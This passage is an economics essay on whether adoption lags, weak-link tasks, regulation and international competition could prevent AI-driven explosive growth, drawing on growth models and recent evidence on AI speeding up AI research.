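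The Federal Reserve heard differing views on this question from economists and technology executives at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists told the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that the use of AI was "wide but shallow", and warned that office workers might suffer a "China shock", like the concentrated job losses that Chinese imports caused in American manufacturing. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives described large productivity gains, and that the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy. The executives and the economists could both be right, because a technology company can reorganise around AI years before the average firm does.

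So far the evidence on reorganised work favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but it covers only a few years, when most of the models in use were much weaker than today's. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. The effects would also start slowly if AI had to pass some threshold of reliability before firms could trust it with whole jobs. If reliability was the obstacle, productivity should rise soon after the models improve, but if organisations were the obstacle, it should lag by many years.

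### Inside the AI companies

Institutions slow the use of AI least inside the companies that develop it. Alexander points out that these companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can do so immediately. If AI speeds up their research, they could develop far more capable models before other organisations have adjusted to the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and that customers would still be slow to adopt new models even if a laboratory developed them very quickly.

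Their reply is convincing for medicines and court cases, which need patients, regulators or judges, but less so for work that a company can do with its own models and computers. When models recently found weaknesses in internet cryptography, for example, companies brought forward their plans to replace it before any customer had used those models.

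## Could these frictions prevent an explosion of growth?

Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times faster than in recent decades, or roughly 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years. Some economists think AI could cause this once it can do most human work. Patents, standards and rules have held some technologies back for decades, but even a long delay does not necessarily make growth slower. If a friction delays everything by the same number of years, growth can be just as fast once it starts, but if it leaves some work slow while the rest speeds up, the slow work can limit overall growth.

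### A fixed delay and a weak link

Suppose every firm uses technology that is ten years behind the best. If the best technology improves by 2% a year, compounding continuously, their technology is at e^(−0.02 × 10), or 82%, of the best level. If it improves by 30% a year, their technology is at e^(−0.3 × 10), or 5%. But the technology in use also improves by 30% a year, because each year firms adopt another year's improvements, so the lag would delay the explosion by ten years without preventing it.

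A lag reduces growth only while it is getting longer. If firms fall another six months behind every year, they adopt only half of each year's improvements, and growth drops from 30% to 15%. This could happen if inventions arrived faster than regulators could examine them. The adoption lags that Comin and Hobijn measured became shorter over two centuries, but technology never improved by close to 30% a year in that time.

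A weak link is a task that stays slow however fast the others become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 20 days of public hearings that nobody can speed up. If machines do the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines it would still take 20 days, so the project can be at most five times faster.

A fivefold gain is still large. Spread over ten years, it amounts to growth of about 16% a year, and over fifty years to about 3%. After that, this source of growth is exhausted. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that a one-off rise in output can produce explosive growth for a while if it is big and quick enough.

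### How much can a few slow tasks hold back an economy?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that the two groups disagree largely about weak links. Economists usually describe weak links with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra units of one add nothing. Between zero and one, more of one input helps, but only up to a limit set by the other. At one or above, there is no such limit.

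In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinite productivity in 80% of the economy makes the economy five times as large, the same result as for the project. The first two rows of the table are Jones and Tonetti's examples, and the others apply their formula to larger shares.

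| What machines do infinitely well | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All mental work, about a third | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of elasticity therefore matters greatly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which infinite productivity in all mental work raises output by less than a fifth. But this calculation assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by nearly half under the same formula. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and equipment move in this way and use an elasticity of 0.5. In their example, automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if workers and equipment did not move.

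Jones and Tonetti build on an earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends increasingly on the work that is hardest to improve. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarise the result as saying that AI could in principle produce an explosion by replacing people in research, but the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth. Jones and Tonetti note that growth can explode in this model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

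Jones and Tonetti added measurements to this theory. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines had taken over each one. They concluded that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. They also found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. That figure falls to 0.1 points if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic".

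They then projected two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and the average income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If 5% of tasks always required people, automating all the rest would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

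The first projection also implies faster long-run growth than it appears to. If tasks never run out but the human share keeps shrinking, long-run growth is Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly new ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume that n is 1%, which gives growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get near that rate. If Φ were 0.90, growth would be 9% a year, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode. Historical data cannot be used to estimate Φ precisely enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect.

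In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones present the work predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation may come sooner than even the faster projection assumes. But that projection starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual American growth per person in normal years.

### What if the slow tasks keep disappearing?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth depends mainly on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. By their measure, this share fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. Each 1% fall adds 1/(1 − σ)% to income, or 1.43% when σ is 0.3, so automation contributed about 2.4 percentage points of growth a year. For 30% growth, the human share would have to shrink by about 21% a year, halving every 3.3 years. That is twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in the computer industry.

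By the same numbers, reserving a few professions for people would eventually end an explosion but not prevent one. If laws reserved 2% of tasks, all equally important, the human share could still fall from 19% to 2%, and output would rise about 25-fold before the laws began to limit it. At 30% growth, that would take eleven years. To prevent an explosion, governments would have to protect a large part of the work that people still do, or slow automation throughout the economy.

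Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In other recent models, this could happen quickly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine two feedback loops, in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others and a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, automating software research fully and other sectors by 5% leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

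*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, production generates data that make machines more productive, and the higher output allows investment in more machines. Each extra piece of data helps less than the last, but data do not wear out, and growth still explodes even though tasks are complements.

These models show that weak links alone do not rule out an explosion of growth, but they do not show how fast automation will spread. A licensing law, a slow approval or a firm that will not reorganise slows automation, and the explosion in these models depends on automation being fast.

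Some tasks may stay slow for technical rather than institutional reasons. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. These inputs are very rough, but they illustrate how an economy could have nearly unlimited expert advice and still be short of electricians. Abolishing every licence and patent would do little to remove that kind of shortage.

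### Can governments keep the slow tasks slow?

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. They describe three kinds of rule that might: limits on the largest training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in places such as courts and hospitals, and copyright laws that deny developers their training data. Such rules would have to last for decades, possibly worldwide, while governments gave up enormous wealth and perhaps military superiority.

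Limits on training would also become harder to enforce over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halves every nine to sixteen months. At that rate, a developer would need between 1/256 and 1/23 as much after six years. They think governments could for some time enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 operations, but that this would eventually require worldwide surveillance.

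Erdil and Besiroglu also point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Workers left illegally, people smuggled out machines and plans, and the government eventually gave up. But the countries receiving the machines wanted them, whereas a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge has to answer to its own government's inspectors, and cheaper computing does not help it hide from them. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is therefore stronger against limits on developing AI than against rules on using it.

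They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and name the strength of regulation as one of the main uncertainties.

### Is one permissive country enough?

Vinge argued that a country which forbids a technology merely lets another get it first, and Europe's division into rival states did let some inventors escape such restrictions. Compound growth strengthens this argument. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output allows everything and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%. World growth is only 4.8% at first. After ten years, the permissive country produces 56% of world output, and world growth is nearly 18%. After twenty years, it produces 93%, and world growth is 28%.

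This assumes that the country can grow alone. In ten years it would need to produce nearly fourteen times as much, which would take vast amounts of machinery, energy and materials. If it had to import advanced chips, the few countries that make them or their equipment could refuse to sell. Other governments could keep out its products. It could export medicines only to countries that approved them, and it could not export most nursing or building work.

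Companies sometimes follow one market's strict rules in other markets too. When Europe required a common charging port on phones, Apple changed its iPhones everywhere, because making two versions was not worth the trouble. A large market with strict rules can therefore influence what companies sell in permissive ones, at least when making one product for everyone costs less than making several.

Governments have also ended up with similar restrictions without a world authority. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many countries tightened their rules on nuclear power or stopped building reactors. Nuclear power supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9% now, although France, South Korea and China kept building. High costs and cheap gas contributed to the decline. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly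 the sheep, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in the United States, which never passed a federal ban.

Neither case put much growth at stake. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, and a country without cloned people loses almost nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think that nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power, because AI could bring both wealth and military advantage. They note that arms control has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, though only nine countries have them after eighty years. Even that record would not be good enough for a ban on AI, which would fail as soon as one large economy ignored it.

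The permissive-country argument is therefore convincing for an economy the size of America's or China's, which could supply most of its own needs. A small country would depend too much on others. An agreement to prevent an explosion would work only if both large powers joined and each believed the other was complying.

### Does AI research escape these frictions?

AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

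Automating the research would not necessarily make progress accelerate, because the remaining discoveries may get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become 1% more efficient. This changes how hard the next improvement is to find and makes the laboratory's models more capable, so they help more with the search. Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people if the two effects together increase the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, and gradually slows if they increase it by less.

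To test this, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. They call this calculation rough, so the gap between 9% and 15% is not a reliable safety margin.

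Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two kinds of progress that cannot replace each other. AI has to become able to do more of the research tasks, and it has to do each one with less computing. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while gains in capability alone force the laboratory to spread the same chips over more tasks. For an explosion to happen, each kind of progress has to double more than once whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

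| Kind of progress | Doublings per doubling of research effort | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the human limit on research rises | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency: research per unit of computing rises | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share ranged from 0% when efficiency improved slowest to 85% when it improved fastest, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. The simulations also leave out the chips needed to train AI models and run experiments, whose supply could limit research even if AI did all the thinking.

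So customers' habits and most licensing rules don't slow AI research, but the frictions that affect chips and electricity do. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops and estimates the chance that each would sustain acceleration by itself. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips is the loop most likely to work but also the most exposed to delay, because it requires factories, power stations and permits, whereas the software loop can run inside a company's existing data centres.

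The laboratories' own evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. DeepMind attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and investment in its organisation. But the following month one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

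OpenAI's data look more like an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

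AI may not be the cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its training runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. At the earlier rate, those two years plus the nine months after February would account for a fall of about 0.06, roughly half the fall that nine months at the new rate produces. Larger training runs could explain the rest. OpenAI's difficulties may also have made the earlier rate unusually low, so a backlog remains a plausible explanation.

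Other measures of AI capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds an earlier acceleration in three of its four measures and attributes it to models that reason before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress even if AI did not invent it. The evidence so far is consistent with AI helping its developers considerably, but does not show that the process sustains itself.

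AI companies might also choose to slow down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each laboratory commit not to exceed certain levels of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss would be one of the measures of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A laboratory could stay within a limit based on loss and still make its models much more capable.

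Even a successful software loop would not by itself make world output grow by 30% a year. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5. Much better AI would have larger effects elsewhere, such as in designing robots or medicines, but factories would still have to build the robots and regulators would still have to approve the medicines. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even after its development had begun to accelerate by itself.

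### How much growth does regulation cost already?

*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate that federal regulation has reduced American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. By that estimate, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012, or about $4 trillion, if the rules had stayed as they were in 1980.

Such estimates depend on how regulations are counted. The 2020 study used RegData, which counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries they affect. This method gives a minor reporting requirement the same weight as a ban on a whole technology. It also misses state and local rules, which include most of those on building and professional licences. The direction of cause is uncertain too, because an industry may acquire more rules when it is already in trouble.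 The study's model attributes the loss mainly to distorted investment, but it cannot rule out every other reason that investment and growth slowed.

Such methods can go badly wrong, as an older estimate shows. In 2013 the economists John Dawson and John Seater counted pages of federal regulations and concluded that rules added since 1949 had cut growth by about two percentage points a year. By their estimate, the American economy would have been more than three times as large in 2011 without those rules. This is very hard to believe, because no large country with lighter regulation has come anywhere near that level of income.

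Both estimates also leave out benefits that output does not include, such as cleaner air and fewer accidents. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* is not independent support for the 0.8-point figure, because Patrick McLaughlin, who helped create RegData, co-wrote both it and the 2020 study.

Some individual examples of delay are easier to believe. Chaudhri and colleagues report that regulatory barriers have slowed the adoption of automated track inspection on American freight railways, although it improves both safety and efficiency. They also explain that officials tend to be cautious because people blame an agency for permitting something harmful but seldom notice the inventions and projects it has delayed. Software could reduce part of this friction. In parts of California, the company Symbium has turned permit rules for home solar panels into code that checks applications automatically. This saves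 time where the rules are clear, but it does not give officials a reason to permit more.

Even if the 0.8-point estimate is right, it tells us little about how much regulation would slow explosive growth. Suppose growth would be 2.8% without the additional rules and is 2% with them. If the rules always subtract 0.8 points, they would reduce growth of 30% to 29.2%. If they always remove the same fraction of growth, they would reduce it to about 21%. If they keep essential tasks slow, growth could be explosive for some years and then almost stop. Data from an economy growing at 2% a year cannot show which of these would happen.
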